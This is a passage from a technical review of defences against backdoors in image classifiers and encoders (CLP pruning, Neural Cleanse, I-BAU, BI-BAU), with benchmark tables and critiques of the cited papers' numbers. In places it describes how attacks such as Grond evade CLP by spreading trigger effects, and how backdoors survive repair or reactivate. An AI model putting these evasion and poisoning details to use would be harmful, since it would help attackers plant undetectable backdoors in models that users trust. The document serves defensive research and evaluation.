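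*BAN* (2024), which presents another backdoor detector, raises a related objection. It points out that Zheng and colleagues do not thoroughly discuss how the Lipschitz constants of single channels relate to that of the whole network, and that estimates of such constants tend to be too high. Because CLP only compares channels, overestimates cause problems only when the bound is much looser for some channels in a layer than for others.

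### Batch normalisation and the reshaped filter

In ResNet-18, batch normalisation follows each convolution. In the trained network, it turns a channel's output $x$ into

$$y=\gamma\,\frac{x-m}{d}+\beta,$$

where $m$ and $d$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, recorded during training, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers. This step is also linear, so CLP merges it with the convolution by multiplying the filter's weights by $\gamma/d$.

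Without this merging step, the filter norms would be a poor measure of sensitivity. Doubling a filter's weights also doubles $d$, so the filter's own norm doubles while its normalised output and merged norm stay the same. If two filters have norms of 1 and 2, and their values of $\gamma/d$ are 3 and 0.5, their merged norms are 3 and 1, so the filter with the smaller original norm is the more sensitive one.

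The other shortcut is to approximate the spectral norm of each filter's convolution. A convolution is a linear map, so it can be written as a matrix, but for one 3×3 filter applied to 64 feature maps of 32×32 pixels, that matrix has 1,024 rows and 65,536 columns, or about 67 million entries. CLP instead arranges the filter's 576 weights as a 64×9 matrix and computes the spectral norm of this smaller matrix. Zheng and colleagues adopted this approximation from earlier work and found the results acceptable.

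The shortcut ignores how neighbouring weights add up as the filter slides across the image. A filter with a single input map and all nine weights equal to 1 has a reshaped norm of 3, but on an image of uniform brightness each output is nine times the input. A filter with one weight of 3 and eight zeros also has a reshaped norm of 3, and it magnifies its input by at most 3. CLP treats the two as equally sensitive, although the first is about three times as sensitive.

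Ignoring edge effects, the true norm of any 3×3 filter that moves one pixel at a time is between one and three times the reshaped norm. The number CLP calculates is therefore not strictly an upper bound, even after allowing for the missing product. An error of up to a factor of three could also change whether a channel counts as an outlier.

The merging step also depends on the network's design. In *Channel Lipschitzness-based Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, rkteddy asks users to adapt the published code for designs such as VGG or pre-activation ResNet. In a pre-activation ResNet, normalisation comes before the convolution, so some convolutions have no normalisation directly after them to merge with.

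### The pruning rule

Let $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_K$ be the merged, reshaped norms of the $K$ channels in a layer. As Zheng and colleagues set out the algorithm, it computes

$$\mu=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k, \qquad s=\sqrt{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\sigma_k-\mu)^2},$$

and prunes channel $k$ if $\sigma_k>\mu+u\,s$. Pruning sets the filter's weights to zero, so the channel no longer responds to the image. CLP does this once for every convolutional layer, without any retraining. The only setting is $u$, the number of standard deviations above the mean at which pruning starts.

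Two invented layers of 64 channels show how the rule behaves with $u=3$.

| Norms in the layer | Mean | Standard deviation | Threshold | Channels pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 at 1.0, one at 3.0 | 1.03 | 0.25 | 1.78 | 1 |
| 56 at 1.0, eight at 3.0 | 1.25 | 0.66 | 3.23 | 0 |

The sensitive channels have a norm of 3.0 in both layers. The second layer has eight of them, which raise the mean and standard deviation so much that none exceeds the threshold.

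CLP would still miss these eight channels if their values were more extreme. If a fraction $p$ of the channels have the same high value and the rest have the same low value, the high ones are $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations above the mean, however large the gap. For eight channels out of 64, this is 2.65, whether their norm is 3 or 300. With seven high channels it is 2.85, and with six it is 3.11, so CLP would prune the high channels if there were six of them but not if there were seven.

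In any layer, at most $1/(1+u^2)$ of the channels can have a sensitivity more than $u$ standard deviations above the layer's mean, by the one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality. CLP can therefore prune at most a tenth of a layer's channels with $u=3$, and less than 4% with $u=5$. CLP uses the ordinary standard deviation instead of Neural Cleanse's median absolute deviation, so a few very sensitive channels can raise the threshold enough to keep other sensitive channels from being pruned.

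CLP therefore assumes that a backdoor depends on a few channels in a layer and that these stand out from the rest. Wang and colleagues' pruning results give mixed support for this. They pruned 8% or less of the last convolutional layer, which is within the limit of what CLP with $u=3$ can remove from one layer, but they pruned 30% of the traffic-sign model's second-to-last layer, which exceeds that limit. CLP prunes many layers at once, though, so it may not need to remove as much from any one of them.

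The rule also prunes channels from healthy networks. ResNet-18 has about 4,800 convolutional channels. If the norms in each layer followed a normal distribution, about six channels would exceed the threshold by chance at $u=3$. Losing six channels would probably do little harm, but real norms may have more extreme values than a normal distribution does, in which case the rule would prune more.

### Trigger-activated change

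A high bound means only that a channel might react strongly to some change in the image. To find out whether such channels react to the trigger, Zheng and colleagues defined trigger-activated change (TAC). For channel $k$ of layer $l$ and a set of test images $D$,

$$\mathrm{TAC}_k^{(l)}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big\lVert F_k^{(l)}(x)-F_k^{(l)}(T(x))\big\rVert_2,$$

where $T(x)$ is the image $x$ with the trigger. This is the average distance between the channel's feature maps with and without the trigger. Calculating it requires the trigger, so it is a tool for researchers rather than a defence.

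Zheng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets backdoor and plotted TAC against the bound for each channel in 20 layers. In some layers, a few channels had extremely high TAC, and most of these also had unusually high bounds. Zheng and colleagues describe the correlation as strong but don't report a coefficient, and the plots cover only one network and one attack. *MARS* (2025), a defence for models that several parties train together, criticises CLP for relying on an observed correlation instead of a derivation.

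We should expect some correlation even without a backdoor. If one channel's merged weights are twice another's, its bound and its response to any added pattern are also twice as large. A white square would therefore tend to change high-bound channels more in a clean network too. The same plots for a clean network would show how much of the correlation is due to the backdoor, but Zheng and colleagues do not provide them.

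Even if every trigger channel had a high bound, other channels might have high bounds too, because a network may need some sensitive channels to tell similar classes apart. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* that a channel with a high bound may be irrelevant to the trigger, and that a channel with high TAC may have little influence on the prediction.

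In ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the largest bound in any layer was 6.09 for a clean network. With BadNets, it was 6.59 when 5% of the training images were poisoned and 7.99 when 0.3% were. With a blended trigger, the figures were 6.49 and 5.76, the second of which is lower than the clean network's. A clean network can therefore have channels about as sensitive as those in many backdoored ones. CLP wouldn't necessarily prune the same channels in both, because it looks for outliers within each layer.

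Two other attacks in the same study show that whether CLP's assumption holds depends on the attacker. DFBA edits a trained network directly and puts the backdoor in a single channel per layer. Its largest bound was 17.8, nearly three times the clean network's, so it should be an easy case for CLP. Grond suppresses overly sensitive channels during training to spread the trigger's effect. Its largest bound was 3.60 with heavier poisoning and 3.18 with lighter poisoning, both well below the clean network's. An attacker who knows about CLP can therefore train a network whose backdoor channels do not stand out.

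Researchers have used TAC more widely than CLP. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) treats TAC as the ideal guide to which neurons a defender should remove, and says that existing methods, including CLP, often match it poorly. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses a version of TAC to compare the effects of different triggers inside language models.

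### The 2022 results

Pruning high-bound channels removed backdoors without much loss of accuracy, which is the stronger evidence for CLP. Zheng and colleagues tested it on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They poisoned 10% of the training images by default and set $u$ to 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ACC / ASR before | After CLP | Tiny ImageNet, ACC / ASR before | After CLP |
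|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, all-to-one | 93.86% / 100% | 93.46% / 1.38% | 62.99% / 99.89% | 62.94% / 0.61% |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 94.60% / 93.89% | 93.69% / 1.06% | not tested | not tested |
| Trojan | 94.06% / 100% | 93.54% / 2.06% | 64.09% / 99.99% | 63.86% / 0.77% |
| Clean-label | 93.14% / 100% | 91.89% / 2.84% | 64.94% / 84.74% | 64.71% / 0.41% |
| Blended | 94.17% / 99.62% | 94.07% / 1.90% | 63.30% / 99.70% | 63.12% / 0.74% |
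| Input-aware | 93.87% / 97.91% | 92.78% / 9.88% | 61.40% / 98.28% | 59.09% / 8.70% |
| *WaNet* (warp) | 94.50% / 99.67% | 94.06% / 0.56% | 60.76% / 99.92% | 59.52% / 1.57% |
| Sample-specific | not tested | not tested | 66.51% / 99.78% | 63.49% / 0.42% |
| Average | 94.03% / 98.72% | 93.36% / 2.81% | 63.43% / 97.47% | 62.39% / 1.89% |

CLP reduced the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 98.72% to 2.81%. Clean accuracy fell by 0.67 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.04 points on Tiny ImageNet. The results cover blended, warped and image-specific triggers as well as patches. CLP makes no assumption about the trigger's appearance or the number of target classes, so it worked as well against the all-to-all attack as against the all-to-one attack. The input-aware attack was the hardest to remove on both datasets.

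Zheng and colleagues compared CLP with four methods that use clean data: ordinary fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD and Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP). They gave each of the four 500 images on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on Tiny ImageNet. ANP perturbs the neurons and removes those whose perturbation harms the output most, whereas CLP estimates how a change in the image affects each channel.

| Method | CIFAR-10, average ACC / ASR | Tiny ImageNet, average ACC / ASR |
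|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 92.47% / 36.07% | 58.91% / 55.93% |
| Fine-pruning | 90.82% / 39.29% | 58.95% / 47.21% |
| NAD | 92.78% / 3.67% | 59.88% / 45.57% |
| ANP | 92.54% / 18.23% | 60.91% / 17.62% |
| CLP | 93.36% / 2.81% | 62.39% / 1.89% |

The ASRs for NAD in this table are averages of its results for the individual attacks, because the averages printed in the paper, 4.30% and 62.13%, do not match those results. The paper's CIFAR-10 results for NAD and ANP are also identical to two decimal places for three of the seven attacks, which looks like a copying error. CLP's averages match its individual results. Its lead on Tiny ImageNet is too large for these errors to explain, but its small lead over NAD on CIFAR-10 is not reliable.

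ANP's high average on CIFAR-10 comes mostly from the all-to-all attack, where it left an ASR of 86.22%. Its average for the other six attacks is about 7%.

Zheng and colleagues varied the share of poisoned training images while keeping $u=3$. Their table of the results appears to have its rows in reverse order. The row labelled 1% nearly matches the main results, which used 10% poisoning. They also report that CLP did worst against the clean-label attack at 1% poisoning, with an ASR of about 10%, but the table has 10.04% in the row labelled 10%.

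If the text is right, the clean-label attack's ASR after CLP rose from 2.84% with 10% of the images poisoned to 5.96% with 5% and 10.04% with 1%. The other four attacks showed no such trend, and CLP kept their ASRs below 7%. Tajalli and colleagues measured higher channel maxima with lighter BadNets poisoning, which is evidence against explaining the clean-label results by less extreme channels under light poisoning.

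CLP is also fast. It took 2.87 seconds on a CPU, while the other methods took 12.35 to 25.68 seconds on a GPU with 500 images. Zheng and colleagues call this almost five times faster than the quickest alternative, although their figures give a ratio of 4.3. CLP's advantage is larger than this ratio suggests because it ran on slower hardware. Unlike Neural Cleanse's, its running time does not grow with the number of classes.

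### How far CLP is data-free

CLP calculates the norms and prunes the channels without any images, but the user has to choose $u$, and the best value varies. Zheng and colleagues used 3 on one dataset and 5 on the other, and gave no rule for choosing the value.

"Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness" also reports results for other values of $u$, which was lowered gradually. The attack success rate usually dropped close to zero well before clean accuracy began to fall, which suggests that CLP prunes the channels most important to the backdoor early on. The range of safe values varied between attacks. For the blended trigger, any value from 3 to 5 worked well. The clean-label attack had the narrowest range, possibly because its channels were less extreme.

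At values of $u$ near zero, the ASR for some attacks jumped back to 100%. Zheng and colleagues say that CLP then prunes nearly all the channels, but that can't be quite right, because at $u=0$ the threshold is the layer's mean, and some channels must lie at or below it. Still, removing around half the channels in every layer would be enough to wreck the network. It may then assign every image to the same class, and if that is the target class, the ASR is 100%.

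The best value of $u$ also depends on the architecture. Zheng and colleagues ran CLP on six networks with BadNets backdoors, two each from the ResNet, VGG and SENet families. For VGG-16, the best $u$ was about 9, which did not work for the others. VGG-16's first two layers have 64 channels each, and in a layer of that size no channel can be more than $\sqrt{63}\approx 7.9$ standard deviations above the mean, so CLP with $u=9$ prunes nothing in those layers. Zheng and colleagues recommend a value between 3 and 4 in general.

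Iwahana and colleagues used $u=3$ throughout, and their results show the risk of a fixed setting. On Tiny ImageNet, CLP reduced the average ASR to 1.84% but lowered accuracy from 62.16% to 52.56%. That is a loss of nearly ten points, compared with one point in the original tests at $u=5$. The two studies trained their networks differently, so the setting may not explain the whole gap. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50, a deeper network than any in the original tests, average accuracy fell from 92.20% to 50.41%.

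Their worst result on CIFAR-10 was for *WaNet*. Accuracy fell from 93.41% to 10.23%, and the ASR stayed at 100%. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a network that put nearly every image in the target class would have about this accuracy. Zheng and colleagues had used the same kind of network, attack and $u$, and got an accuracy of 94.06% and an ASR of 0.56%.

A defender with even a few clean images would notice such a collapse. They could start with a large $u$ and lower it until accuracy begins to fall, since pruning usually removes the backdoor before it hurts accuracy. They might not need labels, because they could count how many of the network's predictions change after pruning. But both checks require images, so in practice CLP is data-free only if the defender trusts a default value of $u$.

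Testing on clean images also can't show whether the backdoor is gone. BackdoorBench's *defense.clp*, a public implementation of CLP, reports both ACC and ASR for the chosen threshold, but it needs triggered test images to measure ASR. CLP produces neither a trigger nor a target class, whereas Neural Cleanse at least recovers a trigger for testing the repaired model.

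## Later tests of what repair costs and what it leaves behind

The original results for Neural Cleanse, I-BAU and CLP do not show which works best, because each method had its own test. I-BAU's main tests used a small network, 20% poisoning and 5,000 clean images. CLP's main tests used ResNet-18 and 10% poisoning, and did not include Neural Cleanse or I-BAU.

The amount of clean data a defender has can considerably change how much accuracy a repair removes. When Xu and colleagues applied fine-pruning to networks without a backdoor, clean accuracy fell by 3.79 percentage points with 1% of the clean training data and by 0.28 points with all of it.

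### The same attacks for all three methods

BackdoorBench standardises most of these choices. By default, it trains a pre-activation ResNet-18 for 100 epochs, poisons 10% of the training images, and gives each defence clean images equal to 5% of the training set. Wu and colleagues also publish the poisoned data and the trained networks, so others can repeat a result or try a new defence on the same models. Their benchmark covers 11,492 pairs of attack and defence, but each entry on the public leaderboard comes from a single run.

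Xu and colleagues ran all three methods in this pipeline on CIFAR-10, with five to eleven networks per attack. They counted a backdoor as removed if the ASR ended at 5% or less and the network lost no more than 20 points of accuracy. Each number in the table is the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points, and "yes" means the method removed the backdoor in at least half of the runs.

| Attack | ACC before | Neural Cleanse | I-BAU | CLP |
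|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.64% | 1.11, yes | 3.85, yes | 1.82, no |
| Blended | 93.41% | 1.28, no | 4.10, yes | 1.19, no |
| LF (smoothed pattern) | 93.36% | 2.43, yes | 4.81, no | 1.85, no |
| FTrojanNN (change to the image's frequencies) | 93.46% | 1.90, yes | 4.36, no | 0.96, yes |
| Refool (fake reflection) | 92.06% | 0.00, no | 4.25, no | 0.78, no |
| Trojan | 93.30% | 1.46, yes | 4.01, yes | 0.81, no |
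| SIG (wave pattern, clean-label) | 84.58% | −2.21, no | −1.60, yes | 0.87, no |
| *WaNet* (warp) | 90.05% | −1.45, yes | −0.96, yes | 2.34, yes |
| BPP (coarser colours) | 91.10% | −1.59, yes | 0.40, yes | 1.41, yes |

Neural Cleanse and I-BAU each pass against six of the nine attacks, though not the same six, and CLP passes against three. I-BAU usually reduces accuracy the most.

CLP's failure on BadNets is surprising, since Zheng and colleagues had used it to reduce that attack's ASR to 1.38%. It may have failed partly because its merging step does not fully suit the benchmark's pre-activation ResNet. Xu and colleagues also ran CLP with its default settings instead of tuning it to each network.

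The 5% threshold is strict. Seven of the eight CIFAR-10 results that Zeng and colleagues reported for I-BAU in their main comparison would fail it, although how they counted ASR may explain some of that gap.

### What repair costs a healthy network

The same procedure might reduce the accuracy of any network, so these losses do not show how much accuracy is lost by removing the backdoor itself. To measure that, Xu and colleagues trained a twin for each backdoored network, using the same design, training schedule and random seed but almost no poisoned images. BackdoorBench does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so most twins had ten poisoned images out of 50,000. The researchers used a twin as a control only if its ASR was below 5%. They then applied the same defence to both networks and called the twin's loss the tare, after the weight of an empty container, which is subtracted when weighing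 its contents.

The main test used BadNets on CIFAR-10 with eleven seeds. I-BAU lowered accuracy by 3.85 points in the backdoored networks and by 5.70 points (95% confidence interval 3.99 to 7.42) in their backdoor-free twins. The accuracy loss reported for I-BAU therefore understates the loss in a healthy network. The twins fell from 93.71% and the backdoored networks from 91.64%, both to about 88%. The twins had no backdoor to remove, so their loss must come from I-BAU's procedure, and most of the backdoored networks' loss probably does too.

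This matters to anyone who runs I-BAU on a downloaded model as a precaution. If the model has a backdoor with probability $p$, the expected loss is

$$(1-p)\times 5.70 + p\times 3.85$$

percentage points. At $p=1\%$ this is 5.68 points, nearly all of it spent on models that needed no repair. I-BAU's loss on the twins was similar for four other attacks, between 4.95 and 6.06 points. CLP was cheaper, taking between 0.7 and 1.6 points from the twins for each attack.

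Neural Cleanse changes a network only if its detector flags a class, so it should leave healthy networks unchanged. In the BadNets test, however, the detector flagged five of the eleven healthy twins, and the repair lowered their accuracy by an average of 2.71 points. It also missed three of the eleven backdoored networks. Across the seven attacks for which Xu and colleagues had valid twins, the detector flagged 16 of 50 twins, more than the one in five expected if mask norms were normally distributed.

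The detector did better in a separate experiment, in which Xu and colleagues used their own implementation on an ordinary ResNet-18. It flagged all 14 backdoored networks and found the right target class each time. The repair removed every backdoor and lowered accuracy by an average of 0.78 points. The detector also wrongly flagged four of the 14 clean twins, each with an anomaly index just above 2.

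Xu and colleagues then repaired every twin, whether or not the detector had flagged it, and the twins lost an average of 3.40 points. They argue that a backdoored network has a small trigger that it can unlearn with little damage. In a clean network, the search can only return a large, diffuse pattern, and training against that pattern does more damage. The detector therefore limits the average loss mainly by making repairs rare.

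### Why some defences appear to improve accuracy

Five of the losses in the table are negative, meaning accuracy rose. For *WaNet* and BPP, Xu and colleagues traced this to a fault in how BackdoorBench trains the networks.

Training normally starts with large changes to the weights and makes smaller ones later, which helps the network settle. For most attacks, BackdoorBench shrinks these changes smoothly over 100 epochs. For *WaNet*, BPP and the input-aware attack, it schedules the first reduction for epoch 100, when training ends, so the reduction never happens. The attacks' inventors had used the same schedule in runs of 600 to 1,000 epochs, and BackdoorBench shortened the runs without moving the reductions. The resulting networks are undertrained, so a defence that trains them further can make them more accurate.

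To confirm the cause, Xu and colleagues swapped the schedules of WaNet and BadNets and changed nothing else. They measured the average loss that fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD caused in the twins.

| Attack | Schedule | Twin's ACC before defence | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WaNet* | faulty (as supplied) | 91.50% | −1.84 |
| *WaNet* | working | 94.18% | 0.78 |
| BadNets | working (as supplied) | 93.71% | 0.50 |
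| BadNets | faulty | 91.09% | −2.08 |

The apparent gain depends on the schedule, whichever attack is used. It also appears in twins with almost no poison, so it cannot come from removing a backdoor. Neural Cleanse's repair, a form of fine-tuning, shows the same effect, raising accuracy by an average of 1.30 points on the three *WaNet* twins that its detector wrongly flagged. I-BAU left accuracy roughly unchanged on the *WaNet* twins but lowered it by 5.70 points on BadNets, so the accuracy lost to I-BAU also depends on how well the network was trained.

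SIG has a working schedule, but its poison directly damages the network. The backdoored networks score 84.58%, compared with 93.83% for their twins, so further training could improve them considerably.

BackdoorBench's overall rating hides these gains. If $\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}}$ and $\Delta_{\mathrm{ACC}}$ are the drops in ASR and clean accuracy, the defence effectiveness rating is

$$\mathrm{DER}=\tfrac12\big[\max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{ACC}})+1\big].$$

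A defence scores 0.97 if it lowers ASR by 98 points and accuracy by 4 points. If accuracy instead rises by 3 points, the second maximum is zero and the score is 0.99, the same as if accuracy had not changed. A reader could not tell from the score that the network was undertrained before the defence.

Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that propose defences and found two that rely on these faulty cases to claim that their defence does not reduce accuracy. The fault matters less in comparisons of defences against a single attack, because every defence starts from the same network.

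Relying on a single run is also a problem. In three of the eleven *WaNet* runs, the attack worked poorly even before any defence, with an ASR between 37% and 75%. A leaderboard entry based on one of those runs would be weak evidence of how well a defence removes backdoors.

### Repair as forgetting

A backdoor may also be easy to restore even when ASR is low. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) study this in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, using an idea from continual learning, where a network learns several tasks in turn. Learning a new task often makes the network worse at earlier ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A defender wants the network to forget the backdoor but keep its ordinary skills.

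They treat the network's history as three tasks: ordinary classification, the backdoor, and the repair. Let $\theta_0$ be the initial weights, $\theta_c$ the weights after ordinary training and $\theta_b$ the weights after the backdoor. A complete repair would make the network give the same outputs as the clean network $\theta_c$, on both clean and triggered images. To analyse this, they assume that the outputs change linearly with the weights. They conclude that the gradient for each image $x_u$ used in the repair should satisfy

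$$\nabla_\theta f(x_u)\parallel(\theta_b-\theta_c), \qquad \nabla_\theta f(x_u)\perp(\theta_c-\theta_0).$$

The repair should reverse the change that the backdoor made, and move at right angles to the change made by ordinary training.

Removing a backdoor can also undo some of a network's ordinary training, as a made-up network with two weights illustrates. Ordinary training moves the weights from (0, 0) to (5, 0), and the backdoor then moves them to (5, 3). Lowering only the second weight by 3 removes the backdoor and returns the weights to (5, 0). Lowering both weights by 3 also removes the backdoor, but it leaves the weights at (2, 0), undoing much of the ordinary training.

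For a method like I-BAU, this requires perturbed images that the backdoored network assigns to the target class but a clean network would still classify correctly. I-BAU searches only for a perturbation that raises the loss, so it may miss the trigger and find a pattern that obscures the object. Training against such a pattern harms accuracy.

The theory assumes that a network changes linearly with its weights, but this does not hold for real networks over long training. Zhu and colleagues note that networks tend to learn the backdoor before the ordinary task, but their theory reverses this order on the grounds that the two barely interfere. The two interfere most in attacks such as Refool and SIG, whose backdoors overlap with ordinary features and are the hardest to remove.

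Their remedy, BI-BAU (Blind Inversion-Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning), keeps I-BAU's alternation between a search and a weight update but changes both steps:

1. The search looks for a perturbation that fools the original backdoored network but not the partly repaired one, which stands in for the unavailable clean network. It also steers the image's features in the direction associated with the backdoor.
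2. The weight update trains the network to classify the perturbed images correctly. One penalty protects weights that matter for clean images, and another encourages change in weights that matter for the perturbed ones.

If the target class is unknown, the search looks for any wrong answer from the backdoored network instead. The results below use this version, with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 5% of the clean training data. Each cell gives ACC / ASR.

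| Attack | Before | Neural Cleanse | CLP | I-BAU | BI-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 90.00% / 99.70% | 89.70% / 1.40% | 77.28% / 6.14% | 89.86% / 1.50% | 88.06% / 1.10% |
| Blended | 90.98% / 100% | 90.62% / 0.00% | 83.96% / 92.10% | 89.96% / 46.40% | 88.27% / 0.20% |
| *WaNet* | 87.28% / 99.90% | 85.60% / 11.36% | 59.66% / 61.90% | 82.46% / 2.80% | 86.63% / 1.20% |
| Refool | 91.25% / 99.30% | 90.02% / 18.30% | 24.28% / 100% | 85.06% / 12.30% | 87.24% / 4.10% |
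| Input-aware | 91.96% / 99.90% | 91.42% / 2.70% | 83.66% / 27.60% | 88.18% / 4.30% | 88.73% / 0.60% |
| ISSBA (sample-specific) | 88.18% / 99.10% | 88.05% / 10.30% | 83.86% / 0.80% | 84.24% / 9.60% | 85.33% / 1.40% |
| SIG | 88.81% / 99.44% | 88.10% / 99.57% | 77.05% / 99.66% | 85.81% / 93.62% | 78.29% / 0.51% |
| Narcissus (clean-label) | 91.18% / 99.78% | 89.90% / 80.88% | 73.08% / 52.84% | 88.68% / 99.68% | 82.30% / 2.24% |
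| Average | 89.91% / 99.64% | 89.17% / 28.06% | 70.35% / 55.13% | 86.78% / 33.77% | 85.60% / 1.41% |

I-BAU left an attack success rate below 13% for five of the eight attacks, so Zhu and colleagues are too harsh when they write that it performs poorly against most of them. It failed on Blended and on the two clean-label attacks, SIG and Narcissus. BI-BAU worked against all eight, but its accuracy on SIG fell by more than ten points.

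Neural Cleanse, the older method, did better than I-BAU on both averages. Its 80.88% figure for Narcissus is doubtful, however, because the paper's text attributes that number to another defence.

The two sets of tests often gave different results. In the runs by Xu and colleagues, I-BAU removed the Blended and SIG backdoors at least half the time, but here it failed against both. Neural Cleanse failed against Blended in most of those runs but reduced the attack's ASR to zero here. A single run can look like a complete success or a complete failure, depending on what the detector flags. CLP did worst in both studies.

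Zhu and colleagues also tried to reactivate backdoors with a retuning attack, which trains the repaired network for a few more epochs on data containing a small number of poisoned images. This training largely failed to implant backdoors in clean networks, so a backdoor's quick return suggests that part of it had survived the repair. The test did not include Neural Cleanse, I-BAU or CLP. The tested method most similar to I-BAU was SAU, which also uses adversarial unlearning. Over ten attacks, SAU's average ASR rose from 10.83% after repair to 77.73% after retuning. BI-BAU's rose from 3.91% to 12.48%, close to the 10.04% for networks repaired with the real trigger.

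Few attackers could retrain a defender's network, but some could send it images and observe its outputs. One such attack, which builds a separate perturbation for each image, achieved an average ASR of 45.74% against SAU and 5.75% against BI-BAU.

### Other inputs that reach the target class

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad and colleagues looked for alternative triggers, meaning different image changes that activate the same backdoor. They first averaged the network's features over clean images and over the same images with the original trigger. The difference between the two averages gives a backdoor direction

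$$d=\frac{\mu_{\mathrm{trig}}-\mu_{\mathrm{clean}}}{\lVert\mu_{\mathrm{trig}}-\mu_{\mathrm{clean}}\rVert_2}.$$

In a network with a BadNets backdoor, shifting the features of clean images along $d$, without changing the images themselves, raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to nearly 100%. This supports the idea that $d$ captures the backdoor's effect.

The researchers then searched for a small change to each image that would make the network predict the target class and push the features along $d$. They allowed each pixel value to change by at most 32 on the 0 to 255 scale. On the unrepaired CIFAR-10 networks, these changes succeeded on 92% to 100% of images, depending on the network and attack.

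They repeated the search after repair. NAD had reduced the original trigger's ASR on CIFAR-10 to between 7% and 10%, but the new changes still succeeded on 63% to 85% of images. After repair with BAN, which fine-tunes the network while disturbing its neurons, the original trigger's ASR was 8% to 21%, and the new changes succeeded on 74% to 87% of images.

Abad and colleagues also gave the defender the true trigger to unlearn, which is the best case for Neural Cleanse's repair. This brought the original trigger's ASR close to random guessing for all attacks except the input-aware one, but alternative triggers often kept working. When the model was trained against those alternative triggers instead, a new search found others. Abad and colleagues did not test I-BAU or CLP.

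Their results do not prove that the backdoor survived, because the search changes each image separately and may be finding ordinary adversarial examples. With the same pixel limit, a standard targeted attack that ignored $d$ also succeeded on 94% to 100% of images on the backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. The main experiments test clean networks only with the original trigger. Running the new search on clean networks would show how much of its success depends on the backdoor. A single new pattern that worked on many images would be stronger evidence, but Abad and colleagues leave the search for one to future work.

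A low attack success rate (ASR) after repair shows only that the network has stopped responding to the trigger used in the test. Yu (2026), in *InstantForget*, notes that a method can also lower ASR by destroying the target class, since a network that never predicts that class has an ASR of 0%. This damage lowers overall accuracy by at most 10 points on CIFAR-10 and half a point on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, so overall accuracy may barely reveal it. Yu therefore reports clean accuracy on the target class separately.

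Some backdoors may also be impossible to find by any practical inspection. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) conjecture that some modern trained networks can contain such backdoors when the user has no clean model for comparison. Their conjecture extends an earlier proof that covers only networks with one layer of random hidden units and assumes that a statistical problem called sparse principal component analysis is computationally hard.

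## Why the methods fit classifiers and what happens on contrastive encoders

Every test of Neural Cleanse, I-BAU and CLP so far used a classifier trained on labelled images. Many users now start from a contrastive encoder instead. A method can work on such an encoder only if its formula makes sense without classes and the backdoor leaves the traces the method relies on.

### What each formula takes from a classifier

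Neural Cleanse needs classes at both stages. Its search lowers $\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(x',t)$, the loss for assigning altered images to class $t$, but an encoder has no score for $t$. Its outlier test then compares mask norms across all $N$ classes, and an encoder has no list of classes.

A defender could replace the target class with a point in feature space and search for the smallest change that moves every image close to it. But there are infinitely many points to try, and no obvious set of norms in which to look for an outlier. *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2024) adds that a defender of an encoder knows neither the target label nor the task the encoder will serve. Some researchers have invented labels for the images to turn the problem back into one about classifiers, but *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues,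 2026) points out that this works only for a closed, finite set of labels.

I-BAU does not loop over classes or need a target class, but it does need correct labels. It searches for a perturbation that raises the loss on those labels, then updates the weights to lower that loss. An encoder outputs features instead of class predictions, so its output cannot be compared with the labels to compute the loss.

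The obvious substitute is the InfoNCE loss, but the defender must then decide which images carry the perturbation. Suppose a trigger gives all images that carry it the same embedding, at right angles to the embeddings of clean images, and that clean images of different things are also at right angles to each other. With two negatives and a temperature of 0.1, the loss depends on where the trigger appears:

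| Images with the trigger | Similarity of the positive pair | Similarity to each negative | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both views of one image | 1 | 0 | about 0 |
| Both views and the negatives | 1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| One view only | 0 | 0 | 1.10 |

In the first case, the loss is already at its minimum, so a search for the most damaging perturbation would miss the trigger. In the other two cases, the search would find it. I-BAU's formula does not determine which of the three to use, because the choice does not arise with a classifier.

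The choice is easier for CLIP, where the correct caption can serve as the correct label. Zhu and colleagues use it this way when they extend BI-BAU, their successor to I-BAU, to CLIP. They perturb only the images, and update the image encoder while leaving the text encoder fixed.

CLP's formula works unchanged on any convolutional network with suitable normalisation layers, because it compares the norms of a layer's channels, which depend only on the weights. Some CLIP image encoders are transformers, which consist mostly of other kinds of layer, so CLP would have to be adapted for them. The evidence behind CLP also comes from supervised learning. Zheng and colleagues observed in a classifier that the channels most affected by the trigger tended to have high norms, and they used classifiers to choose the pruning threshold $u$. The formula doesn't guarantee that the same holds in an encoder.

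A defender can also avoid the problem by attaching a downstream classifier $g$ to the encoder $f$ and treating $h=g\circ f$ as an ordinary classifier. All three methods can then run unchanged. But the defender has to choose the classes, and they may not include the attacker's target class.

The backdoor can still have an effect in that case. Li and colleagues trained a backdoored encoder on CIFAR-100 and attached a classifier for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The classifier got 53.3% of clean images right but only 18.1% of triggered ones, and it put most of the misclassified triggered images into a single class. They suspect that this class lies near the original target in feature space. A class-by-class search could therefore find a shortcut even with the wrong list of classes, although the defender would learn little about the attacker's aim from the class it identified.

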